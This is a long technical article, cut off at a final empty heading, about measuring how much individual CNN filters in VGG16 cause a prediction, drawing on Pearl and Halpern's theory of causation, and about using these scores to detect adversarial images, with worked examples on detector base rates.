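# Causal importance of filters in image classifiers and its use in detecting adversarial images

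## Image classifiers, their filters and adversarial images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which compute the label using hundreds or thousands of small learned pattern detectors called filters. A filter's causal importance is how much a particular prediction depends on it. Researchers usually estimate it by switching the filter off, running the rest of the network again and measuring how much the prediction changes. Several groups have used these measurements to detect adversarial images, which are pictures that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels them.

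### One photograph through VGG16

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the network VGG16. Although it is old, experiments on filter importance still use it, and its simple layout makes it easy to follow. Simonyan and Zisserman trained it on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

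The network receives the photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer has 64 filters. Each is a block of 27 weights, three pixels wide, three pixels high and three colours deep. The network places the block over one spot in the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Then it moves the block by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The results from all positions form the filter's feature map, a grid with high values wherever the picture contains the filter's pattern. The 64 feature maps together are the input to the second layer, so each filter there has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights.

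VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers. Five pooling steps each halve the width and height of the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. As the maps shrink, the number of filters per layer grows from 64 to 128, 256 and finally 512, for a total of 4,224 across the network. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map of 14 by 14 values, and each value depends on a region of up to 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the photograph. Filters in early layers respond to edges and textures, while those in the last layer can respond to whole parts of objects, which is the usual reason for studying that layer.

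After a final pooling step, three fully connected layers turn the 512 maps into 1,000 numbers, one for each class. These are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the network converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)).

Suppose there were only three classes, with logits of 5 for panda, 3 for bear and 1 for dog. The probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability, here panda. The probabilities must add up to one, so panda's probability can rise either because its own logit rises or because the other logits fall. This matters for any method that infers a filter's importance from the probability.

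### Adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an earlier convolutional network, classified correctly and changed them so little that a person can hardly see the difference. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their demonstration "ostrich", whatever it showed. Random noise was much less effective than deliberate changes. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, 51% of the digits still got the right label after random noise had made them hardly readable. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they targeted to zero.

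In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a simple classifier to explain why the direction of a change to an image matters so much more than its size. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Let n be the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight. An attacker moves every pixel value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, which shifts the sum by εmn. For an input as large as VGG16's, with ε at one grey level out of 255, the shift is about 590m. This is the same shift as changing 590 pixel values with average-sized weights across their full range. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

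Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. They point to the success of attacks that are based on this argument and need little computation. Theoretical work on this weakness continues, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The usual formal definition, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues give it in *Square Attack* (2019), starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly. An altered image x̂ is adversarial with bound ε if the classifier gives it a different label, if x̂ is still a valid image, and if

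‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the distance between the two images. Most detection experiments use the max-norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value, and some use the Euclidean distance. Under the max-norm, an attacker may change every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than ε.

Papers state ε either on a scale from 0 to 1 or on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, so an ε of 8 on the second scale is about 0.03 on the first. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε at or below 16 out of 255 in most of their experiments, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. The bound only approximates whether two images look the same, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no such distance measures human perception perfectly.

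An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder. On ImageNet the difference is large, since an untargeted attack may achieve no more than turning one breed of sled dog into another. Five attacks recur in the detection literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every pixel value by ε in one step, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.
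- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that step many times at a smaller size and keeps the total change within ε.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), makes the same kind of repeated step from random starting points within the bound.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that yields the wrong label, where the three methods above work within a fixed allowance.
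- Square, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps the ones that help, using only the classifier's output scores.

All the attacks except Square are white-box, meaning that the attacker needs to know the classifier's inner workings. Square is a black-box attack, though Debbi's *CausAdv* (2024), which detects adversarial images using filter importance, mistakenly lists it as white-box. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) treats BIM and PGD as one attack, whereas Debbi runs them separately and gets different results.

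Attacks can also fail. Kurakin and colleagues call every output of their methods an "adversarial image", though they point out that none of the methods guarantees a wrong label. With ε at 8 on 6,000 ImageNet photographs, Debbi counted 5,613 successes for untargeted FGSM and only 3,451 for Square. If a trial counts every attacked image as adversarial, its detection rate is therefore an average over images that fooled the classifier and images that did not.

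### Detectors and how to score them

A detector is a test that runs alongside the classifier and either accepts an input as normal or flags it as adversarial. It typically computes one number from the input and flags the input if that number passes a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean (unaltered) images it flags. Loosening the threshold so that the detector flags more inputs raises both rates.

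To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

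Much of the area that AUC measures lies at false-positive rates too high to be acceptable. Yang and colleagues also report the true-positive rate at fixed false-positive rates, and this can differ greatly between tests with similar AUCs. They tested their detector against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, using two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet. The detector's AUC was 0.967 on ResNet and 0.958 on DenseNet, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught 33% of the adversarial images on ResNet and 7% on DenseNet.

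Low false-positive rates matter because attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is adversarial and that a detector catches 95% of adversarial images with a false-positive rate of 5%, which sounds good. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean inputs, which is 495. Of its 590 alarms 95 are right, or about 16%. In general, if b is the share of inputs that are adversarial (the base rate), then

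share of alarms that are right = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% in the same example lifts the share to 49%, and cutting it to 0.1% lifts it to 91%.

Detection trials don't show this because they usually test on about as many adversarial images as clean ones. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 originals. The formula gives the following for their DenseNet result.

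| False-positive rate | Adversarial images caught | Right alarms if half the inputs are adversarial | Right alarms if 1 in 100 is adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 88% | 7% |
| 5% | 66% | 93% | 12% |
| 10% | 88% | 90% | 8% |

So if 1 input in 100 were adversarial, at least seven of every eight alarms from a detector with an AUC of 0.958 would be false at each of these settings. The 1-in-100 rate is an assumption, and it is probably too high for many deployed classifiers.

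The problem is an old one in computer security, where Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. Erbacher (2022) revisits this argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and finds that most machine-learning detectors of network intrusions still have a false-alarm rate of around one in a hundred, with a rare exception near one in a thousand. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends measuring AUC only over the range of false-positive rates that a user could tolerate, and reporting precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Few results in the literature on adversarial images are reported this way, so the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is often the best available substitute. Even that rate holds only for the attacks tested, and an attacker who knows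 the detector can target it as well as the classifier.

### Why filter importance might show the difference

A photograph of a panda and its adversarial copy look alike, but VGG16 labels the copy "ostrich". The network's three fully connected layers compute the logits only from the 512 feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and the same maps always produce the same logits. Some of those maps must therefore differ between the two images. Examining the filters could expose the adversarial copy if its "ostrich" label depends on a mix of filters that is unusual for photographs of ostriches.

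Yang and colleagues saw something similar with pixels. They masked each pixel value in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell, to map the pixels that the prediction depends on. The maps for an image and its adversarial copy looked plainly different, even though the images looked much the same. They conjecture that attacks tend to push an image into an unstable region, where small changes to the input have large effects on the output. Debbi applies the same reasoning to the filters of the last layer.

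Whoever runs a detector has only the suspicious image, so they cannot measure how much its importance scores changed from those of the original. For the detector to work, the scores of adversarial images must fall outside the range that clean images produce, and clean images vary a great deal. Yang and colleagues checked this and found that most of their adversarial images had more widely spread scores than an arbitrary clean image.

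A single filter may also not be the right thing to measure. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activate one unit in a high layer and found that they had features in common, but they found common features just as easily for random mixtures of units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole more than in any one unit. If they are right, an attack could be visible in a combination of filters even though each filter looked normal on its own. However, they tested only what units respond to. Finding out how a unit affects the prediction requires an experiment on the running network.

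## What it means for a filter to cause a prediction

Experiments of this kind rest mostly on a theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Its basic object is the structural causal model, a list of variables with one equation for each. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, write the equations as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ).

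PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, the variables that directly determine it, and Nᵢ stands for noise from outside the model. The sign := marks a one-way assignment, so changing a parent can change Xᵢ, but setting Xᵢ by hand doesn't change its parents.

A convolutional network already has this form. Narendra and colleagues treat each filter as a variable whose parents are all the filters in the layer before. The image supplies the outside influence, and a trained classifier like VGG16 adds no noise of its own. Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question about such a model. For some filter in the last convolutional layer, say number 212, they are:

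- Prediction: among the photographs on which filter 212 happens to be silent, how often does VGG16 answer "panda"?
- Intervention: if someone forced filter 212 to zero on every photograph, how often would VGG16 answer "panda"?
- Counterfactual: VGG16 labelled this photograph "panda" while filter 212 was active. Would it have done so if the filter had been at zero?

Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x), which replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The result can differ sharply from observing that X equals x. Suppose two filters both respond to black-and-white fur, but the later layers use only one of them. The unused filter's activity predicts the label "panda" just as well as the used filter's, but setting the unused filter to zero doesn't change the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a small network with this property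 in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. In that network, a probe, which is a model trained to read information out of internal values, finds information that has no effect on the output.

In medicine or economics, researchers often can't intervene and have to work out the effect from observations. One standard formula is

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, PA = z) P(PA = z),

where the sum runs over every combination z of values that the parents of X can take. For a filter this is hopeless. Narendra and colleagues calculate that a filter in VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, can have 256 parents, so even if each parent were only on or off there would be 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, combinations. They don't need the formula, because they can carry out the intervention and look at the result.

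Causal effects are unusually easy to study in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues describe neural networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which the usual problem of unobserved variables does not arise. We can therefore measure the exact effect of filter 212 on the probabilities by switching it off. We can also find out what the network would have predicted for a given image without the filter by rerunning that image with the filter set to zero. It is still difficult to decide which interventions to make and what result would count as showing a cause.

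### Causes that a single removal misses

Under the simplest definition, a filter is a cause of the label if the network would have given a different label without it. This is counterfactual dependence, which lawyers call the but-for test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, traces most modern definitions of causation back to this idea, which the philosopher David Lewis developed in 1973. The test needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as the label being "panda". Many methods for scoring filters loosen the test by counting any fall in the probability of "panda".

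The but-for test fails when causes are redundant. Suppose a network outputs "panda" if filter 1 or filter 2 fires, and both fire on a particular photograph. Removing either filter alone leaves the label in place because the other still fires, so neither is a cause under the test. But the label disappears if both are removed, and nothing else in the network produced it.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, respond that an effect need not depend on its cause in the actual situation, as long as it does so under some suitable change of circumstances. Applied to one filter and one label, their definition of an actual cause requires that:

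1. the filter did fire, and the network did give the label;
2. there is some way of setting other variables such that (a) changing the filter now changes the label, while (b) leaving the filter as it was keeps the label.

Part (b) rules out cases where changing the other variables is enough on its own to change the label. The full definition also requires the label to stay the same when any of the remaining variables are set back to their original values. A further condition, minimality, removes unnecessary variables from causes that consist of several variables.

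In the redundant case, we change the circumstances by switching off filter 2. The label then depends on filter 1, because it stays the same if filter 1 is kept and changes if filter 1 is also removed. Filter 1 is therefore an actual cause, and by the same argument so is filter 2.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no verdict into a degree. A cause has responsibility

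1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on it. Each of the two redundant filters needs one other change, so each has responsibility 1/2. A filter that passes the but-for test has k = 0 and responsibility 1, and a filter that is not a cause has responsibility 0. Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each has responsibility 1/6.

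How much this matters for real classifiers depends on how redundant they are. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Part of its evidence is that engineers can prune many networks, or train smaller copies of them, with little loss of performance. This evidence is indirect because a network might have spare parts without having a spare for the filters behind a particular prediction. But if redundancy is as common as the paper claims, testing filters one at a time will regularly give a score of zero to filters that matter. The paper concludes that researchers may have to search over sets of components instead.

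A related problem arises when one cause prevents another from acting. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. Similarly, a filter in an early layer could suppress a later filter that would otherwise have produced the same label. If an experimenter removes the early filter, the later one becomes active and the label stays the same. If the experimenter also holds the later filter at its suppressed value, the label disappears. The equivalent setting in the rock example is one in which Billy throws and misses. Chockler and Halpern find that Suzy's responsibility is 1 if the model allows this setting and 1/2 if the model assumes Billy never misses. For filters in different layers, the result can therefore depend on whether the experimenter recomputes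 the intermediate values or holds them fixed. Filters within one layer do not feed into each other, so methods that use only the last convolutional layer avoid this complication, although they still have to deal with redundancy.

Researchers still dispute the definition. Halpern's 2015 version allows other variables to be held only at their actual values, which rules out switching off filter 2 when it fired. Under this version, the two redundant filters together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) refers to dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and adds another proposal. For work on filters, the disagreement is mostly about terminology, because under either of Halpern's definitions an experimenter has to remove both filters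 together to discover what they do.

### Ranking the regions of an image by responsibility

Searching over sets of filters takes a lot of computation. The 512 filters in VGG16's last convolutional layer form 130,816 pairs, about 22 million triples and roughly 10¹⁵⁴ sets in all, and testing each set requires another partial run of the network. Chockler and Halpern report that even deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete when every variable has two values. No known method is fast in every case, so responsibilities for a real network have to be approximated.

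*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) applies a simplified definition of a cause to regions of an image, assuming that the regions do not influence each other. A pixel is then a cause of the label if there is a set of other pixels such that painting any or all of them in a background colour does not change the label, but painting the whole set and the pixel does. The size of the smallest such set is k.

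Their algorithm first divides the image into four regions. There are only 16 ways to mask four regions, so it can try them all and calculate each region's responsibility. It then divides every region with a responsibility above zero into four, repeating this until the pieces are very small or all equally responsible. The result depends on where the first cuts fall. For example, if the object is in the middle, all four quarters may be equally responsible. To reduce this effect, the algorithm averages over many random divisions. Finally, it ranks the pixels by responsibility and adds them to a blank image, highest first, until the classifier gives the original label.

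The shortcut assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible regions. Chockler and colleagues admit that this assumption could fail in theory but say they never saw it fail in practice, which they attribute to the continuity of images. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but filters in a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no obvious way to divide 512 filters into four blocks and discard some of them. The assumption of independence suits filters better, at least within a layer, because no filter there takes another's output as input.

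Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, also object that responsibility, as a score, counts how many changes are needed to alter the prediction but ignores how large their effect is. Suppose a network gives "panda" a probability of 0.90. Removing one filter lowers this to 0.45, just below the probability of "bear", while removing another lowers it to 0.02. Both filters have responsibility 1, because removing either one alone changes the prediction.

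### Necessary filters and sufficient filters

Removing a filter tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the prediction fails without it. It is a separate matter whether the filter is sufficient, meaning that the prediction survives when only that filter remains. Xuan and colleagues measure both on a scale of probabilities. For a set of filters F and a class with original probability p,

necessity = (p − p without F) / p,

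sufficiency = (p with only F) / p.

If the panda probability falls from 0.90 to 0.09 without filter F, the necessity of F is 0.9. If the probability is 0.72 with F alone, the sufficiency of F is 0.8.

The two properties separate completely in simple cases. In each row below, all the filters named in the rule fire.

| Rule for giving the label | Label after removing one filter | Label with only one filter left | Responsibility of each filter |
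|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 or filter 2 | stays | stays | 1/2 |
| Filter 1 and filter 2 | lost | lost | 1 |
| Any two of filters 1, 2 and 3 | stays | lost | 1/2 |

Redundant filters are each sufficient but not necessary for the label, so keeping one filter alone can detect a contribution that removing it would miss. When the label requires both filters, each is necessary but not sufficient. When it requires any two of three filters, each contributes, but neither removing a filter nor keeping it alone shows this. Combining the two tests therefore helps with redundancy, but sets of filters must still be tested.

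In Xuan and colleagues' heat maps for a photograph that VGG16 labels "dog-sled", the sled comes out as necessary and the dog as sufficient. For a gull, a wing is necessary and the head is sufficient. These values are relative, because they rescale each map so that its highest point is 1. A bright sled is therefore the most necessary part of that picture, but it may still be far from indispensable. Strict readings of "necessary" and "sufficient" would be hard to reconcile here, because if the dog alone were enough for the label, removing the sled should not change the label unless something else in the picture counts against "dog-sled".

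### Whole filters as variables

All of this treats a filter as one variable, although its feature map in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 consists of 14 × 14 = 196 numbers. The theory of causal abstraction says when such grouping is legitimate. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, compare a detailed model with a coarse one. A function τ translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, and each permitted intervention i on the detailed model has a counterpart ω(i) in the coarse one. Let M_L(u, i) be the state of the detailed model under outside conditions u and intervention i, and M_H the same for the coarse model. The models must satisfy

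τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(u′, ω(i)),

where u′ is the coarse description of u. In other words, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening in the coarse model.

In constructive abstraction, the detailed variables fall into separate groups and each coarse variable depends only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern expect this version of abstraction to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as particularly useful for AI models. Filters seem to fit it well, because the 100,352 values in the last convolutional layer fall into 512 groups of 196, and removing a filter sets its group to zero.

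However, choosing the last layer does not automatically satisfy the conditions. The coarse model contains only the last layer's 512 filters and leaves out the earlier layers, which a full model of VGG16 includes. Changing a filter in an earlier layer alters the last layer's feature maps, but this intervention has no counterpart in the coarse model, which violates the definition of constructive abstraction. Beckers and Halpern discuss a similar case from physics, where the detailed model contains an object's mass, velocity and height and the coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone alters both energies, but it does not correspond to any single change to the energies. They solve the problem by not permitting interventions on the mass alone, which leaves a weaker but still valid abstraction. The same solution works for filters if the only permitted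 interventions are on whole feature maps in the last layer. Claims about causes then apply only to those interventions.

Problems also arise if the coarse model replaces a feature map with a single number, such as its average or whether the filter is on or off. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing variables with their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. VGG16's fully connected layers have separate weights for each position in a feature map, so two maps with the same average can produce different logits. The on-off filters in the examples above are therefore simplifications.

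Narendra and colleagues offer some evidence of how much such a reduction can lose. They reduced each feature map to one number, fitted equations that predict each filter's number from those of the previous layer, and measured how accurately the resulting model classified CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The model's accuracy was 90.2% for VGG19, close to the network's own 91%, but only 72.7% for ResNet32, compared with the network's 92.4%. For LeNet5, a small older network, the model reached 83.0% and the network only 70.6%, so the model was not reproducing the network's answers. Accuracy is a weak test here because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many images. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) provides a stricter standard by measuring how far a coarse model departs from the detailed one under interventions, although the result depends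 on the distance measure chosen.

A valid abstraction need not be the best one. The same 100,352 values could be grouped by position instead of by filter, giving 196 groups of 512, and this grouping would satisfy the conditions equally well if interventions were limited to whole groups. The theory therefore permits treating filters as variables but gives no reason to prefer them. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of units look as meaningful as single units, which suggests mixtures as another possible choice of variable. A mixture draws on many filters at once, so it does not correspond to any separate group. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of valid abstractions that cannot be divided into groups in this way.

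An importance score does not show what a filter represents, because two groups of neurons with different roles can have the same score. The claim that filter 212 carries the information "round ears" therefore needs a further test, and Geiger and colleagues propose one called an interchange intervention. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that some group of its neurons stores the sum of the first two. They run the network on 1, 2, 3 and replace the values in that group with the ones from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They also applied the method to two networks trained on a logical reasoning task about sentences, and found that one partly matched the proposed structure and the other did not.

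### Causes of the label and causes of the object

The causes described so far all concern the network's output. A filter that responds to sofas may be an actual cause of the label "cat", with responsibility 1, if the training photographs showed many cats on sofas. But the sofa did not make the animal a cat, and a person would not accept it as a reason for thinking so. Carloni's (2025) thesis on medical imaging, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, describes deep networks as poor at telling correlation from causation and prone to learning shortcuts that fail on, for example, chest X-rays from a different hospital. Intervening on the network can expose a shortcut by showing that the label depends on it, but it cannot show that the label should depend on it, because the intervention does not change anything about the patient or the cat.

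Claims about causes are also relative to a model, as Halpern and Pearl emphasise. One event can count as a cause of another in one model but not in a closely related one, and Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength of their definition. The claim that a filter caused a prediction holds for one network, one image and one choice of replacement for the filter's normal output.

The wrong label of an adversarial image has causes in the same sense that a correct label does, so finding causes is not enough to tell the two kinds of label apart.

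## How a filter's importance is computed

A detector needs a number for each filter's importance to compare the causes of a correct label with those of an adversarial one. Researchers compute this number in several ways, which can give different results for the same filter on the same photograph. Sometimes the results differ even on whether the filter helped or hurt the label.

### Removing one filter

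The most direct way is to run the network with the filter and then without it. Debbi takes the predicted class's probability P, removes one filter, and takes the same class's new probability P′. The difference is the filter's counterfactual information:

CI = P − P′.

Debbi calls a filter causal for the prediction if its CI is above zero, and non-causal otherwise. Non-causal filters include those with a negative CI, whose removal makes the predicted class more likely. The term "non-causal" is unfortunate for these filters, because removing one does change the prediction. Debbi interprets them as supporting some other class. The definition refers to Halpern and Pearl's theory, but the calculation leaves all the other filters unchanged, so CI is a graded but-for test. Both filters in a redundant pair therefore get a CI of zero.

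Suppose a network has only two classes, panda and bear. Panda's probability then depends only on the margin m, which is panda's logit minus bear's:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Three filters add 3, 1 and −1 to the margin and nothing else contributes, so m = 3 and P = 0.953.

| Filter removed | Margin left | P′ | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that adds 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| The one that adds 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
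| The one that adds −1 | 4 | 0.982 | −0.029 |

The first filter adds three times as much to the margin as the second, but its CI is six times as large. The second and third filters move the margin by equal amounts in opposite directions, yet the absolute value of the second's CI is more than twice that of the third's. This happens because a probability of 0.953 can rise by at most 0.047 but can fall by as much as 0.953.

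The distortion gets much worse as the network becomes more confident. If other filters add another 7 to the margin, P is 0.99995 and the first filter's CI shrinks from 0.453 to 0.0009, although the filter still adds 3 to the margin. Neural networks usually calculate in single precision, in which the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. At a margin of 25, all three filters would therefore have a CI of zero, and Debbi's definition would make them all non-causal. Recording the fall in the margin instead of the probability would avoid this, since it gives 3, 1 and −1 at any level of confidence.

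CI can also be positive for a filter that has no effect on the predicted class's logit. The earlier logits of 5 for panda, 3 for bear and 1 for dog gave panda a probability of 0.87. If removing a filter raises bear's logit to 5 and changes nothing else, panda's probability drops to 0.50. The filter's CI is then 0.37, entirely because the filter lowers bear's logit.

Scoring the 512 filters of VGG16's last convolutional layer for one image takes 513 passes, one with every filter in place and one for each removal. A filter in that layer affects only the pooling step and the three fully connected layers after it, so each removal requires rerunning only those layers. They account for about 124 million of the network's 15.5 billion multiplications, and the 512 partial passes together take about as much computation as four full ones. Filters in early layers take more computation because nearly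 the whole network has to run again for each. The 6,000 clean ImageNet photographs in Debbi's experiment needed about 3.1 million removals in the last layer alone.

### What to put in the filter's place

Removing a filter means replacing its output with some other value, usually zero. In VGG16, zero has a natural meaning because a filter outputs zero when it detects nothing. But a filter might be active on almost every photograph. Setting it to zero then measures the effect of losing a constant that later layers depend on, regardless of what the picture shows.

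Alternatives include the filter's average feature map over many photographs and its feature map from a different photograph. The choice can even change the sign of the score. In the panda example, suppose the filter that adds 3 on this photograph adds 2.5 on average and 5 on some other photograph of a panda. Substituting the average map would then lower the total by 0.5, while substituting the map from the other photograph would raise it by 2.

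| Replacement for the filter's output | Margin | CI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.453 |
| Its average | 2.5 | 0.028 |
| Its value on the other photograph | 5 | −0.041 |

A filter's importance score depends on what replaces its output, and none of the three scores is the true importance. Replacing the output with zero measures the effect of having the filter at all, while replacing it with its average measures the effect of what is particular to this photograph. Replacing it with the output from another photograph compares two photographs, so that score is useful only after averaging over many replacement photographs. With 20 replacement photographs per filter, the 512 filters need 10,240 partial passes.

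Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, argue that an ideal reference point would lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither label. They also cite earlier work on a weakness of fixed reference values such as zero. With filters, for example, an engineer could add 10 to every value in one feature map and lower the constants in the next layer to compensate. The network would give the same answers, but setting the map to zero would now take away 10 more at every position, so the filter's CI would change. Replacing the map with its average would give the same CI in both versions.

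Xuan and colleagues remove a filter by setting its weights to zero. If the filter's bias, the constant it adds, is left in place and is positive, the result is a uniform feature map instead of an empty one. An importance score is therefore incomplete without the value that replaced the filter's output. *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy applied to oral FTIR*, which applies responsibility scores from image classification to medical spectra, defines responsibility only for a given trained model and a given way of masking.

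Removal can also put the network in a state that no photograph would produce. If two filters respond to black-and-white fur and always fire together, the later layers never received one without the other during training. The change in their output when one is missing is a real effect of the intervention, but it may be poor evidence of what the filter does on ordinary photographs. A map borrowed from another photograph is natural by itself, though not in combination with the other 511 maps. An average map may not be natural even by itself, because it spreads a weak response over the whole grid where a real photograph would produce a strong response in one place. Removing a filter is a mild change if its output is often zero on clean photographs, which is simple to check.

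### Fitting a simpler model of the network

A different approach is to build a simplified copy of the network, called a surrogate, and intervene on that instead. Narendra and colleagues used one because deleting a filter, retraining the whole network and testing it again takes a lot of computation. Their surrogate is the model described earlier, which represents each feature map by one number and predicts it from the numbers of the previous layer. To include interventions in the data, they also ran the network with a random 10% of a layer's filters set to zero and recorded the effects on later layers. To score a filter, they set its number to zero in the fitted equations, recalculated everything that depends on it, and measured how far the surrogate's accuracy fell over the whole set of images.

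The score therefore applies to a dataset and not to one prediction, and a detector cannot use it as it stands.

Narendra and colleagues tried two kinds of number to represent each feature map. The first was a single bit for whether the map's overall size was below a threshold. The best regressions predicted these bits with an average accuracy of 98.7%, but the complete surrogate classified images worse than random guessing. They suspect that one bit keeps too little information. In a layer of 512 filters, that accuracy still means six or seven wrong bits, and the next layer's equations take those errors as input. If most maps fall below the threshold on most images, always guessing "below" would also score well.

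The second kind of number, predicted with linear equations, was the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values in the map. On VGG19, the mean squared error averaged 0.36 and was 12.9 for the worst filter. On ResNet32, it averaged 3.4 and was 307 for the worst filter. Some filters are therefore much harder to predict than others, and scores that depend on them are less trustworthy.

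The accuracy figures given earlier are consistent with a wide range of disagreement between a surrogate and its network. If one model is right on 83.0% of images and the other on 70.6%, they disagree on at least 12.4% of images, and on as many as 46.4% if they never get the same image wrong.

| Network | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Smallest possible disagreement | Largest possible disagreement |
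|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet32 | 92.4% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| LeNet5 | 70.6% | 83.0% | 12.4% | 46.4% |

LeNet5's surrogate correctly classifies some images that LeNet5 gets wrong, and these make up at least 12.4% of all the images. A faithful copy would repeat those mistakes, so the surrogate's filters must work differently from LeNet5's on these images. Narendra and colleagues call the accuracies satisfactory and don't discuss why the surrogate's is higher than LeNet5's. VGG19's surrogate could be a good copy, but showing that would require comparing it with VGG19 image by image, preferably with filters removed.

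Linear equations also cannot represent a redundant pair of filters. A chain of linear equations is itself linear, so in the surrogate the effect of removing two filters is always the sum of their separate effects. Narendra and colleagues suggest more flexible equations as future work. They also publish a ranking of VGG19's filters, which lists 15, 11 and 20 in the first layer as important and 8, 55 and 10 as unimportant. They don't test the ranking by removing those filters from VGG19 itself, which would take one run over the test images per filter and no retraining.

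Other surrogates change what the variables are or what the model predicts. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, train autoencoders, networks that compress data, to extract recognisable concepts from a classifier's activations. They then fit a Bayesian causal model to these concepts instead of the filters. The model in *CXPlain* learns to estimate how much each input matters without using the classifier's inner workings. This makes scoring fast after training, but the scores are predictions and can be wrong.

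### Averaging over orders of removal

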